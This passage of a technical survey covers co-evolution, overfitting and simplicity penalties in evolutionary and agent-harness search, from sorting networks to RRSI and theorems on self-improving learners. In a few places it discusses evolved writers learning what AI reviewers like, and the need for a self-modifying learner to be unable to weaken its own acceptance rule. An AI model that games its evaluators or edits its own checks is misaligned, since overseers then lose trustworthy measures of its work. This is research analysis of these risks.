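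This is better evidence about search than about overfitting. A network that sorts every sequence of 0s and 1s sorts everything, so $2^{16}$ = 65,536 tests are enough to prove a 16-value network correct or reveal a flaw. Hillis also tried changing the tests without evolving them, but he gives no results for those runs. His comparison therefore doesn't show whether the tests had to evolve or only had to change.

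### A large fixed set against small evolving ones

Pagie and Hogeweg (1997) made the missing comparison. Their searches looked for the formula

$$\frac{1}{1+x^{-4}} + \frac{1}{1+y^{-4}}$$

using 676 evenly spaced points with x and y between −5 and 5. One search scored every formula on all 676 points. Another scored it on nine points from a co-evolving population, in which a point's fitness was the error of the formula in the same square of a grid. A third used nine random points.

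*An Examination of Coevolutionary Learning* (Williams, 2004) repeated the experiment with more runs and added a search that scored each formula on the whole co-evolving population. A run succeeded if it found a formula that was accurate at all 676 points.

| Points used to score a formula | Successes in 1997 | Successes in 2004 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 676 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 50 |
| Nine random points | 7 of 20 | 7 of 50 |
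| Nine co-evolving points | 9 of 20 | 39 of 50 |
| All 2,500 co-evolving points | – | 26 of 50 |

The full set gives the most information about each formula, but it never led to a success. Pagie and Hogeweg argue that a formula tested on the full set must reduce its error everywhere at once. With nine points, a formula that is right in one region can survive and improve elsewhere later. The runs in the repeat study fit this explanation. With the full set, formulas improved through small repairs, while the exact solutions mostly appeared in one large jump.

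In the original study, the final formulas averaged 44 symbols with co-evolving points and 68 with the full set. When Pagie and Hogeweg tested formulas on a much denser set of points, the formulas evolved on a few points at a time generalised better, even though mutations damaged them more. In the repeat study, 25 of the 39 successful co-evolution runs found an exact solution.

Evolving the points worked only slightly better than changing them at random in the 1997 study, but much better in Williams's 2004 study. Part of the reason is that Williams scattered the first points at random, whereas the 1997 searches started with every point in the same place. When he copied that starting arrangement, the success rate of co-evolution fell to about the 1997 level. He could not explain why randomly changed points did worse in his runs than in the 1997 ones.

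He also tested whether co-evolution works simply by keeping the population diverse. He ran a search that used the full set but gave formulas more credit for solving points that few others solved. This kept diversity high, but only 6 of 50 runs succeeded.

Results also depend heavily on the problem. Panait and Luke compared six ways to choose cases, two of which were adversarial. The adversarial methods took the top two places on the ant trail and the bottom two on the multiplexer. On each of the other two problems, one of them came first and the other last.

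### Tests that are too unusual

Co-evolving tests can also cause a kind of overfitting. Pagie and Mitchell (2002), in *A comparison of evolutionary and coevolutionary search*, evolved rules for a row of 149 cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. A rule repeatedly updates every cell based on its three neighbours on each side. The whole row should turn to 1s if it started with more 1s than 0s, and to 0s otherwise. A mediocre rule spreads solid blocks, such as runs of seven or more 1s. Better rules send signals along the row, which lets distant regions influence one another.

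Only 2 of 100 runs found a signalling rule when every generation used new random starting rows, compared with 86 when the rows co-evolved with the rules. The evolved rows contained patterns that the mediocre rules got wrong, such as a long block of 1s in a row of mostly 0s, which random rows seldom contain.

In a third version, only the share of 1s evolved and the computer drew the row itself at random, so no traps could form. Only 23 of 100 runs found a signalling rule, but the best rules from those runs classified an average of 80% of random test rows correctly, compared with 76% for full co-evolution. Pagie and Mitchell suggest that rules evolved against traps became less general. The averages leave out runs that found no signalling rule, so they compare 86 runs with 23 that may have been luckier. If Pagie and Mitchell are right, traps help the search find a better kind of rule but then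 make that rule less accurate on ordinary rows. Finishing the search on random rows might prevent that loss, but they did not try this.

### Cycling and archives of past opponents

Suppose the formula x · x + |x| has taken over the population in the search for x² + x. It is wrong on every negative number, so the tests shift to negative numbers. The formula x · x − |x| is right on all of those and takes over, but it is wrong on every positive number, so the tests shift to positive numbers and x · x + |x| returns. Each formula scores full marks for a while, even though it is right on only 11 of the 21 numbers.

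The rules for rows of cells can cycle in the same way. A rule that always answers 0 alternates with one that always answers 1, while the test rows alternate between mostly 1s and mostly 0s. Researchers call this cycling *Red Queen dynamics*, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

The usual remedy is to keep earlier tests in an archive. If the tests 3 and −3 stay in use permanently, each of the two formulas fails one of them, and only x · x + x passes both.

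In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of an archive in Core War, a programming game from 1984. Short programs called warriors share one computer memory, and each is meant to keep running while making the others crash, for instance by overwriting their code. In each round, a search driven by a language model evolves a warrior to beat the champions of earlier rounds, and the winner joins the archive of champions.

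In a battle between $N$ warriors, the scoring distributes $N$ points evenly over the length of the battle, and the warriors still running at each moment split that moment's points equally. If one of two warriors crashes halfway through, it gets 0.5 and the survivor gets 1.5. A warrior that loses every battle can therefore still improve its score by lasting longer.

The researchers counted cycles of three champions in which the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. Searches that used up to ten past champions as opponents produced 77% fewer cycles than searches that used only the latest champion.

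As an archive grows, each evaluation takes more computation, and each new opponent changes the score less than the one before. The archive also contains only opponents that the search has produced.

### Skill against current opponents only

A chess program whose opponents all open with the king's pawn is not penalised if it would lose to every other opening. This can happen without any cycling.

In Core War, Kumar and colleagues first ran a separate search against each of 294 warriors written by people. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied 96.3% of the human ones, but on average a single evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9%. When the search ran for many rounds with changing opponents, the champions did increasingly well against 317 human warriors used only for testing, even when each new warrior had to beat only the latest champion. One evolved warrior, which the researchers chose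 as a strong example, beat or tied 84.5% of human ones.

Every round started from the earlier champions, so later warriors were also the product of much more search. The changing opponents may therefore not explain all of the improvement.

A strategy can score well against its current opponents just because they are weak. *Measuring Generalization Performance in Co-evolutionary Learning* (Chong, Tiño and Yao, 2008) defines the generalisation of a strategy $h$ as its average result $G(h)$ against all possible opponents, and estimates it by the average result $\hat G(h)$ against $N$ random ones.

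Chebyshev's inequality limits the error without any assumption about how the results are distributed. For results between 0 and 1,

$$P\big(|\hat G(h) - G(h)| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le \frac{1}{4N\varepsilon^2},$$

so estimating a strategy's true average to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes up to 2,000 opponents.

A follow-up, *Improving Generalization Performance in Co-evolutionary Learning* (Chong, Tiño and colleagues, 2012), uses the fact that average results are close to normally distributed. This cuts the number of opponents needed in the example to about 400. The researchers then used such estimates to guide the search in the board game Othello and in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Generalisation improved with fairly small samples and without the large swings of ordinary co-evolution.

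The measure also depends on where the random opponents come from. *The performance profile* (2016) compared players in the same two games against opponents of varying strength. Players evolved against random opponents did well against mediocre ones, while co-evolved players did better against strong ones. If most random opponents are mediocre, the average will favour players evolved against random opponents, even if the user expects to face strong ones.

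A group of strategies may generalise better than any of its members. *Relationship between generalization and diversity in coevolutionary learning* (2009) reports this for populations in which different specialists beat different opponents. To benefit, a user needs a way to choose which specialist plays.

### When one side is too far ahead

Suppose a search for sorting programs starts with tests that are all lists of 1,000 items. Every early program fails every test, so selection has no basis for preferring one program over another, just as if they had all passed. Researchers call this *disengagement*.

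The remedy is to reward tests for being moderately difficult. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) takes its idea from natural parasites that do their hosts little harm, and reports encouraging results on sorting networks. If a test defeats a share $x$ of the candidates, one reward of this kind is

$$\frac{2x}{v} - \frac{x^2}{v^2},$$

which is highest at $x = v$. With $v = 0.5$, a test that defeats half the candidates earns 1, while a test that defeats all of them earns 0, the same as one that defeats none.

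In the work on rows of cells, Pagie and Mitchell scored the rows in a way specific to the task. Rows with nearly equal numbers of 0s and 1s are the hardest to classify, so a row that a rule misclassified scored higher the further it was from an even split.

Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley applied the same principle to whole environments in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer* (2019), usually called POET. It maintains a collection of obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker, each paired with its own controller. The system does three things repeatedly:

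1. It improves each controller on its own course, using an evolution strategy.
2. It makes new courses by mutating those whose controllers do well, for instance by widening a gap or raising a stump. A new course enters the collection only if an existing controller's score on it falls within a set range, which excludes courses that are trivial or hopeless.
3. It tries controllers on one another's courses and replaces the local controller if a visitor does better.

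These transfers could correct a controller's bad habit. On flat ground, one walker had settled on dragging one knee to move. A copy moved to a course with stumps, where it had to learn to stand up. Its descendant then returned to the flat course and outperformed the knee-dragging walker.

POET also produced walkers for courses so hard that the same training method failed when it started on them directly. This shows that training on easier courses first can help. But each walker specialised in its own course, so the result does not show that any of them could cross an unseen course.

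### Impossible tests and regret

If no candidate passes a test, the scores don't show whether the test is hard or impossible. A maze generator that earns points when a robot fails can get the maximum score by walling off the goal, and the robot learns nothing from such a maze.

In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Michael Dennis, Natasha Jaques and colleagues (2020) proposed a system called PAIRED that rewards *regret* instead of failure. It trains three neural networks by reinforcement learning rather than evolution. One network builds mazes, and two others, the learner and a second agent, try to solve them. The builder's reward is

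$$\text{regret} = \text{score of the second agent} - \text{score of the learner}.$$

The table compares this with a reward for the learner's failure, using made-up scores between 0 and 1.

| Maze | Learner | Second agent | Reward for failure | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Winding corridor | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

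Rewarding the builder for regret instead of the learner's failure leads it to build winding corridors rather than wall off the goal. Once the learner can solve these corridors too, regret on them falls to zero, and the builder has to find a harder layout that the second agent can still solve.

The accuracy of the regret estimate depends on the second agent's skill. If a maze is solvable but both agents fail to solve it, its estimated regret is zero, so the builder is not rewarded for offering it.

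Dennis, Jaques and colleagues tested the learner on unfamiliar mazes designed by people, where it did better than learners trained on random mazes or with a builder rewarded when the learner failed. In 2022, Jack Parker-Holder, Minqi Jiang and colleagues returned to evolution with ACCEL, which makes small edits to levels with high estimated regret. ACCEL trained a single agent, which transferred better than PAIRED's to unseen mazes and handled unseen obstacle courses.

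Regret is hard to estimate, though. In *No Regrets* (2024), Alexander Rutherford and colleagues found that the estimates used in practice tracked the agent's success rate rather than its regret, so agents spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered. They instead chose levels with a high value of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate. This value is 0.25 for a level the agent solves half the time and zero for one it always or never solves. The change improved results in several environments, which suggests that choosing levels of intermediate difficulty can work better than using a poor estimate of regret.

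*MOSAIC* (Gungordu, Xiong and Fekri, 2026) uses a comparison much like regret to evolve test instances for heuristics that a language model writes. The problems include finding a short tour through a set of cities and packing a knapsack. The system takes two heuristics and evolves instances on which the first does as badly as possible relative to the second, then swaps them and repeats the process. For tours, it compares the two by the ratio of their lengths, so tours of 130 and 100 give a ratio of 1.3. If both heuristics produce terrible tours of 200, the ratio is 1, so the system does not reward an instance for being hard for both.

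The system stores the results in a grid like that of MAP-Elites, except that the cells represent kinds of instance. Each cell holds up to three instances and the heuristic that does best on them. At the end, the system uses a separate validation set to pick a few heuristics that complement one another.

Gungordu and colleagues started the tour search with 50-city instances and tested the resulting heuristics on instances with up to 200 cities. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the heuristics, the best of three on each 200-city instance gave tours 14.8% longer than the best known, compared with 16.0% for the strongest rival method. Evolving the instances contributed modestly to the system's performance. In a separate test on 50 and 100 cities, keeping the instances fixed raised the average excess length from 9.6% to 10.2%, while not mutating the heuristics raised it to 15.3%.

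The knapsack results show a limit to this generalisation. The search evolved heuristics on problems with 100 items, and one set of runs used GPT-5-nano. On problems with 50 items, the best of three evolved heuristics fell short of the optimum by 0.18%, compared with 0.57% for a simple greedy rule. On problems with 500 items, the greedy rule did better, falling short by 0.14% compared with 0.18%, even though the evolved heuristics had three attempts at each problem.

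### When the evaluator evolves too

In the systems above, co-evolution changes the distribution of test cases but not the scoring code $s$, so the criterion for success stays the same. A list is either sorted or not, and a warrior either keeps running or crashes.

Some tasks, such as writing a scientific paper, have no fixed score. A language model can act as the judge, and the search can evolve the judge along with the solutions, but both may then change in ways that don't serve the task's purpose. If the judge starts giving higher scores to long introductions and the papers evolve to include them, scores can rise in every generation without the papers improving.

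*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) uses an *anchor*, a fixed set of examples with known answers, to try to prevent this. The anchor is a set of papers with recorded accept or reject decisions for reviewers, and a set of proofs that people have graded for judges of mathematical proofs.

The search proceeds in stages. During each stage, one frozen evaluator scores all the candidates while the search develops challengers to it. At the end of the stage, a challenger replaces the evaluator only if it does better on the anchor. The system then deletes every score that the old evaluator influenced, so that candidates don't compete on scores from different evaluators.

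If scores are estimated inexactly, a slightly worse evaluator can replace a better one, just as a slightly worse finalist can be chosen on validation data. When each estimate is within 3 percentage points of the true score, one replacement can lower the score on the anchor by at most 6 points. Testing every evaluator on the whole anchor removes this risk.

The guarantee covers only the kinds of examples in the anchor. A reviewer from the comparison search, which kept its criterion fixed, accepted AI-generated papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human ones. Iacob and colleagues therefore collected the AI-generated papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted, and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted AI-generated and human papers at similar rates. It agreed with 80% of the recorded decisions, though the more lenient reviewer had agreed with more of them.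 Equal acceptance rates are fair only if the two groups of papers are equally good, and no human reviewer read the AI-generated ones.

This also makes the results for writers hard to interpret. After a similar amount of search, a panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of papers from the co-evolved writer and 21.8% from a writer evolved under a fixed reviewer. All four reviewers preferred the co-evolved writer, so it hadn't just learned one reviewer's preferences, but it may have learned what AI reviewers like in general.

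For proofs, the ranking depended on which graders were used. With the co-evolved grader on the panel, the best co-evolved prover scored 4.33 out of 7 and a system designed by people scored 4.07. Without that grader, the scores were 4.03 and 4.08.

In another experiment, Iacob and colleagues changed the task instead of the evaluator. The candidates were agents that write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The search scored each agent by how well its robot walked forward. After the first stage, the researchers put an obstacle in the robot's path and made it larger as the search went on. A comparison search used the original walking task throughout. To test transfer, the researchers then had agents from both searches write rewards for jumping, a task neither search had used.

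| Search | Average jumping score | Runs that produced a jumping robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Walking only | 0.306 | 3 of 5 |
| Walking with growing obstacles | 0.365 | 5 of 5 |

The difference in the last column could easily be chance, because two failures placed at random among the ten runs would both land in the walking-only group 22% of the time. The obstacle course may also have brought the search closer to jumping, since a robot has to lift its body to get over an obstacle. The obstacles followed a schedule set by the researchers and did not evolve, so the experiment supports varied training tasks rather than co-evolution.

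## Preferring simpler solutions and smaller changes

A designer can also reduce overfitting by favouring simple candidates, which requires no extra cases. The usual argument is that a short program has less room to store case-specific answers. A table of right answers needs a new entry for every case, whereas the formula x · x + x has five symbols however many cases it has to pass.

The simplest form of this preference, called *parsimony pressure*, subtracts a penalty from the score:

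$$F_\lambda(h) = \hat F(h) - \lambda \cdot \text{size}(h).$$

Here size(h) is the number of symbols in candidate $h$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the original example, x · x + x and x · x + |x| both get all four search cases right. The formula with |x| has one more symbol, so any positive $\lambda$ makes the correct formula score higher. But if $\lambda$ is above 0.1875, the one-symbol formula x scores higher than both, although it is right only for 0.

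A length penalty can also remove a correct part of a rule. The rule "divisible by 4" identifies leap years correctly in 397 years out of 400. Adding the exceptions for century years raises the score by only 0.0075, so if they take six more symbols, any penalty $\lambda$ above 0.00125 per symbol gives the shorter, wrong rule a higher penalised score.

The *minimum description length* principle sets the penalty less arbitrarily. It adds the length of each candidate program to the length of a list of corrections for the cases the program gets wrong, and the candidate with the lowest total is best. Suppose each correction takes 12 bits. A 40-bit rule with three errors then totals 76 bits, so a 60-bit rule with no errors is better. If the 40-bit rule had only one error, its total would be 52 bits and it would be better.

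### Counting short programs

A counting argument makes the intuition precise. There are fewer than $2^{L+1}$ programs of at most $L$ bits. A program that is right in less than 90% of situations has a chance below $0.9^n$ of passing $n$ independent cases. The chance that any such program of at most $L$ bits passes them all is therefore below

$$2^{L+1} \times 0.9^n.$$

If each symbol takes four bits, keeping this chance below 5% requires about 170 cases for programs of up to 5 symbols and about 1,350 for programs of up to 50. The guarantee covers every program up to that length, so it holds however the search found its program.

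The guarantee holds for short programs only because there are few of them. It would also hold for an equally small list of long programs, provided the list was fixed before anyone saw the cases.

### Four meanings of "simple"

Length is only one of several things people mean by simplicity:

- *Length* is the number of symbols or lines. Adding (x − x) · (x + 3) to a formula makes it longer without changing any output.
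- *Behavioural complexity* is how irregular the outputs are. The rule "answer yes if sin(a · x) is positive" is short, but with enough digits in the constant a, it can give any chosen pattern of answers on a suitable set of points, however large.
- *Running cost* is the time, memory or text a candidate uses. A two-line loop can run for a year, while a huge table answers at once.
- *Edits per step* is how much a child differs from its parent. Twenty generations of single edits can still produce a complicated program.

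### Growth without overfitting, and overfitting without growth

Programs in genetic programming tend to get longer without getting much better, which researchers call *bloat*. *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) reviews the explanations. One is that any given behaviour can be produced by many more long programs than short ones, so a search that selects for behaviour will mostly find long programs. Another is that code with no effect, such as (x − x) · (x + 3), protects fit programs from damage, because a mutation inside the second bracket doesn't change the program's behaviour. Walter Tackett found in 1994 that average growth was proportional to selection pressure, and that programs did not bloat when selection ignored fitness.

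Selection pressure drives both bloat and overfitting, so they often appear together, and researchers have suspected that bloat causes overfitting. But Žegklitz and Pošík cite earlier work that found overfitting even in a search without bloat. In their own experiments, the search overfitted badly on the Forest Fires data although it typically produced small formulas.

Gagné, Schoenauer and colleagues, in *Genetic Programming, Validation Sets, and Parsimony Pressure*, provide evidence of the opposite case, growth with little effect on unseen cases. They evolved classifiers for six datasets, including medical diagnoses, credit decisions and spam, and compared four set-ups with 100 runs each per dataset:

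- The baseline used all the training data for fitness and kept the tree with the lowest error.
- The parsimony set-up preferred the smaller tree whenever two trees had exactly the same training error.
- The validation set-up used two-thirds of the training data for fitness. In each generation it took the trees that no other tree beat on both error and size, scored them on the remaining third, and kept the best.
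- The last set-up combined parsimony with validation.

The table shows average results for two of the datasets.

| Dataset and set-up | Training error (%) | Test error (%) | Tree size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breast cancer, baseline | 1.7 | 3.4 | 83 |
| Breast cancer, parsimony | 2.1 | 3.5 | 22 |
| Breast cancer, validation | 2.3 | 3.3 | 34 |
| Breast cancer, both | 2.8 | 3.3 | 7 |
| German credit, baseline | 22.7 | 29.3 | 175 |
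| German credit, parsimony | 22.6 | 29.1 | 142 |
| German credit, validation | 25.3 | 29.5 | 78 |
| German credit, both | 25.7 | 29.6 | 55 |

On the breast cancer dataset, the combined set-up cut the trees to less than a tenth of their original size with almost no change in test error. Across all six datasets, its test error stayed within 1 percentage point of the baseline's. The gap between training and test error shrank on five, but only because training error rose.

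Parsimony alone changed the gap by less than 1 point on every dataset, probably because size only broke exact ties, so the rule mainly removed code that didn't affect the training error. A stronger penalty could also remove memorised patches, but it might remove correct exceptions too. Gagné and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which parsimony pressure had interesting results for generalisation, and one in which a bias towards simple solutions sometimes increased the error on unseen data.

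Their own results support short programs for reasons other than accuracy. Small trees are easier to read, and the combined set-up needed 45% to 85% less computation. Test error also varied less between runs on four of the six datasets.

### Restricting changes to an agent harness

A search over agent harnesses can limit each change instead of the size of the final harness. *RRSI* (Regularized Recursive Self-Improvement; Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) lets a language model edit any part of a harness but restricts how the model proposes edits and which edits are kept. The coding experiment runs this process for 20 rounds.

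1. **Edit budget.** The model writes two new versions of the harness. Early in the run, each version may combine up to four separate edits, and by the end only one. In round $t$ of $T$, the limit is

$$b_t = b_{\min} + (b_{\max} - b_{\min}) \cdot \tfrac12\big(1 + \cos(\pi t/T)\big),$$

   rounded to a whole number. With fewer edits, it is easier to tell which one caused a change in the score.

2. **History.** The model sees which edits earlier rounds tested and what they did to the score and running cost. If the search has stalled for three rounds, one of the two versions must try a part of the harness that no tested edit has changed.

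3. **Critic.** Before scoring, another call to the language model reads the changed code. It rejects edits that contain task names, answers or other content specific to the benchmark, as well as edits that add inert code.

4. **Noise band.** Repeated runs of the unchanged starting harness differed by up to 3 passes in 178 attempts, or 1.7 percentage points. A new version may score at most that much below the best score so far.

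5. **Cost allowance.** If the gain over the current harness is larger than the noise band, the number of tokens the agent uses may rise by 10%, plus 25% for every additional pass. A smaller gain earns no such allowance. The new version must then save tokens or introduce a kind of component that no accepted edit has used.

6. **Pruning.** If no edit to a component has raised the score in the last four rounds, the system asks the model to remove what it added there.

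Two versions from the opening round show how the cost rule works. Both told the agent to check its work before finishing. One gained seven passes, or 3.9 percentage points. The rule allows 185% more tokens for a gain of that size, and the search accepted it. The other gained three passes and used 26% more tokens. The search rejected it because the gain was within the noise band.

Xia and colleagues ran separate searches for coding, office work and engineering design, all with Claude Opus 4.8, then repeated each search once. They also ran the evolved harnesses unchanged on benchmarks the searches had not used.

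| Benchmark | Use | Starting harness | First run | Second run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Search | 74.2 | 80.2 | 82.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Other benchmark | 82.0 | 83.8 | 83.4 |
| Harvey LAB (legal work) | Search | 89.4 | 90.5 | 90.8 |
| Harvey LAB | Unseen tasks | 86.9 | 89.2 | 88.8 |
| JobBench | Other benchmark | 36.0 | 40.7 | 41.3 |
| GDPval | Other benchmark | 48.8 | 52.3 | 51.7 |
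| APEX-Agents | Other benchmark | 34.2 | 37.9 | 38.2 |
| EngDesign | Search | 50.0 | 54.9 | 54.3 |
| Frontier-Eng | Other benchmark | 17.7 | 22.0 | 22.0 |

In the first run, the largest gain on another benchmark was 4.7 points, on JobBench. (The abstract gives 4.3, which is the gain on Frontier-Eng.) Language models graded the office work, so a harness might have been fitted to their preferences, but fixed simulators and tests graded the engineering designs. The 95% confidence intervals for all the first run's gains exclude zero. These intervals reflect uncertainty from the choice of tasks, and the close agreement between the two runs suggests that luck in the search mattered little.

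### Comparison with four earlier methods

The paper compares RRSI with Meta-Harness, AHE and two newer methods, TTHE and HarnessX. TTHE keeps several harnesses and lets an agent choose among them, while HarnessX assembles harnesses from standard modules. All the methods started from the same harness and had the same number of candidates. The paper tabulates each method's results only for office work. The table here shows those results and the results of removing RRSI's restrictions. Its last column is the average over JobBench, GDPval and APEX-Agents.

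| Method | Harvey LAB, search tasks | Harvey LAB, unseen tasks | Other benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 89.2 | 40.6 |
| AHE | 90.7 | 88.7 | 39.2 |
| TTHE | 91.1 | 88.5 | 38.0 |
| HarnessX | 91.8 | 89.1 | 39.7 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |
| RRSI without limits on proposals | 90.7 | 88.8 | 41.9 |
| RRSI without limits on acceptance | 91.5 | 88.7 | 41.0 |
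| RRSI without either | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 |

All the methods did about equally well on unseen Harvey LAB tasks. RRSI did better only on other benchmarks, so the earlier methods seem to have specialised in Harvey LAB rather than memorised its search tasks.

The final harnesses are consistent with this. Meta-Harness added a 730-word working method that reflects how Harvey LAB grades documents. TTHE added about 8,500 words of instructions, about 1,000 of which apply only to marked-up versions of a source document. RRSI accepted just 4 edits out of 32 evaluated candidates. Those edits make the agent recheck its coverage and read its finished files for problems such as missing source values. Both checks are useful in many kinds of office work.

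Removing either group of restrictions raised the score on the search tasks and lowered it on other benchmarks. But each group combines several rules, so the experiment doesn't show whether the edit budget, the history or another rule was responsible. There is little direct evidence for the critic. In the coding search it rejected only 1 of 38 candidates, for changing a different component from the one it declared.

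RRSI also reduced token use. Its office harness used 2.42 million tokens per attempt, 36% fewer than the 3.80 million used by the harness from the unrestricted search, although the abstract gives the reduction as 30%. Both evolved harnesses used more tokens than the starting harness, which used 1.56 million.

These results support combining a limit of a few edits per step with a rule that extra running cost is accepted only for a clear gain. They do not test whether a shorter harness generalises better.

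### Many features that still generalised

*Evolutionary Search for Automated Design of Uncertainty Quantification Methods* provides evidence against judging programs by how many parts they have. Its candidates are programs that use the internal signals of a small language model to estimate whether a factual claim is wrong. The prompt asked for at most three features, such as the average probability of the words in the claim. Claude models used 10 to 30 instead, and their best program had 36.

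The search scored candidates on one dataset of claims, PopQA. The best evolved programs beat the strongest existing method on six of nine datasets and tied on one, although eight of the nine were not used in the search. The evolved programs had limited success on another task, deciding which of a model's longer answers to trust, where many did worse than simply using the probability of the whole answer.

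The paper presents this as surprising because classical theory predicts overfitting when there are many features. But 36 features are not many for the PopQA training set, which has at least about 1,800 claims.

It is also unclear how much the evolutionary search contributed to generalisation. The researchers took the features from two evolved programs and fitted new weights with logistic regression, a standard statistical method. They report that the evolved weights generalised slightly better. Their table of results on the eight other datasets supports this for one program, but logistic regression did slightly better on average for the other. Good features may therefore matter more than how the search weights them.

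Longer programs tended to perform better when Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5 wrote them. Length and performance had no consistent relationship for the other four models, including the newer Opus 4.6. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of complexity, because no experiment limited Claude to three features. But it does show that programs with many features can generalise, so a strict limit on features could have excluded the best programs.

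### Double descent and complex genomes

The case against measuring complexity by counting parts is stronger for large neural networks. According to classical statistics, the error on new cases falls as a model gains parameters, then rises as the model starts to fit noise. In many large networks, the error peaks when the model has just enough parameters to fit the training data exactly, then falls again as more are added, a pattern called *double descent*.

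There may be only one curve with ten coefficients that passes through ten given points, and it can swing wildly between them. Infinitely many curves with 1,000 coefficients pass through the same points, so a learning method that tends towards smooth solutions can find a smooth one. Double descent is therefore evidence against measuring simplicity by the number of parameters, but not against preferring simple behaviour.

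*Generalization as the great leap in evolvability* (Frank, 2026) applies this to natural selection by treating the connections in a gene network as parameters and past environments as training data. If a network has far more connections than it needs to cope with past environments, many settings of those connections work equally well. Frank argues that evolution should tend to find the settings that generalise because they occupy larger regions of the space of possible settings. He predicts that yeast will generalise more than bacteria, multicellular organisms more than single cells, and old gene circuits more than recent ones.

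The article is a theoretical argument with no new data. Much of its underlying theory concerns networks that learn by following a gradient, and mutation and selection may not share their tendency towards smooth solutions. Spare parameters alone did not prevent overfitting in the model by Kouvaris and colleagues, where a network with 256 interactions had to fit three targets of 16 values each and overfitted unless the model penalised connections. Comparing yeast with bacteria would be a weak test because they differ in many other ways.

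### Limiting what a search can reach

A search that could have produced almost anything can still produce a simple candidate. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies the whole set of rules that a self-modifying learner could end up with. It measures the set's capacity by its *VC dimension*, the largest number of cases on which the rules can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers.

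Rules of the form "yes if x is at least a" have a VC dimension of 1, because none of them returns yes for a smaller number and no for a larger one. Tables that return yes for up to $k$ stored cases and no for all others have a VC dimension of $k$. The sine rule described earlier has an infinite VC dimension, although it has only one adjustable constant.

The main theorems assume that training and validation cases are independent draws from one fixed distribution and that the error on each case is between 0 and 1. They concern how much data a learner needs and do not cover computing time.

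The first theorem is about the union of all the sets of rules that the learner can reach by modifying itself. Some fixed number of cases is enough to learn to a given accuracy and confidence, whatever the distribution, if and only if this union has a finite VC dimension. Limiting each set separately is not enough, because a set that contains one program has dimension 0, but the union of such sets for every possible program has infinite dimension.

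The second theorem gives a rule for accepting changes safely. Before looking at the validation data, someone fixes a family of rules with VC dimension at most $K$, and the learner may never leave it. Let $\varepsilon$ be a margin such that, with high probability, every rule in the family has a validation error within $\varepsilon$ of its true error. The learner accepts a change only if

$$\text{new validation error} \le \text{old validation error} - (2\varepsilon + \tau).$$

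Each of the two validation errors is off by at most $\varepsilon$, so every accepted change lowers the true error by at least $\tau$. The learner can reuse the same validation cases because the margin covers the whole family. The guarantee also requires that the learner cannot weaken the acceptance rule.

The margin is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{(K + \ln(1/\delta))/n}$ for $n$ validation cases and a failure probability of $\delta$. With a constant of proportionality of 1, $K = 10$, 1,000 cases and 95% confidence, a change has to lower the validation error by about 11 percentage points, which few useful edits would do.

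Infinite capacity rules out a guarantee that holds for every distribution, but a particular search may still generalise well. Wang, Dorchen and Jin say they are not claiming that models with many parameters fail. They prove that a learner's capacity can grow without limit if its objective directly rewards capacity and it can always find an edit that adds capacity without worsening the fit. The score in an ordinary evolutionary search doesn't directly reward capacity, but they note that capacity can still grow without limit if nothing caps it.

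Limiting program length satisfies the theorem's condition, because programs of at most $L$ bits have a VC dimension of at most $L$. But TTHE added 8,500 words to its harness, which is around 400,000 bits, and a limit that high would require a very large number of independent tasks for the guarantee to be useful. The theorem therefore supports restricting the whole set of programs a search can reach, whereas RRSI restricts each step and deliberately does not limit that set.
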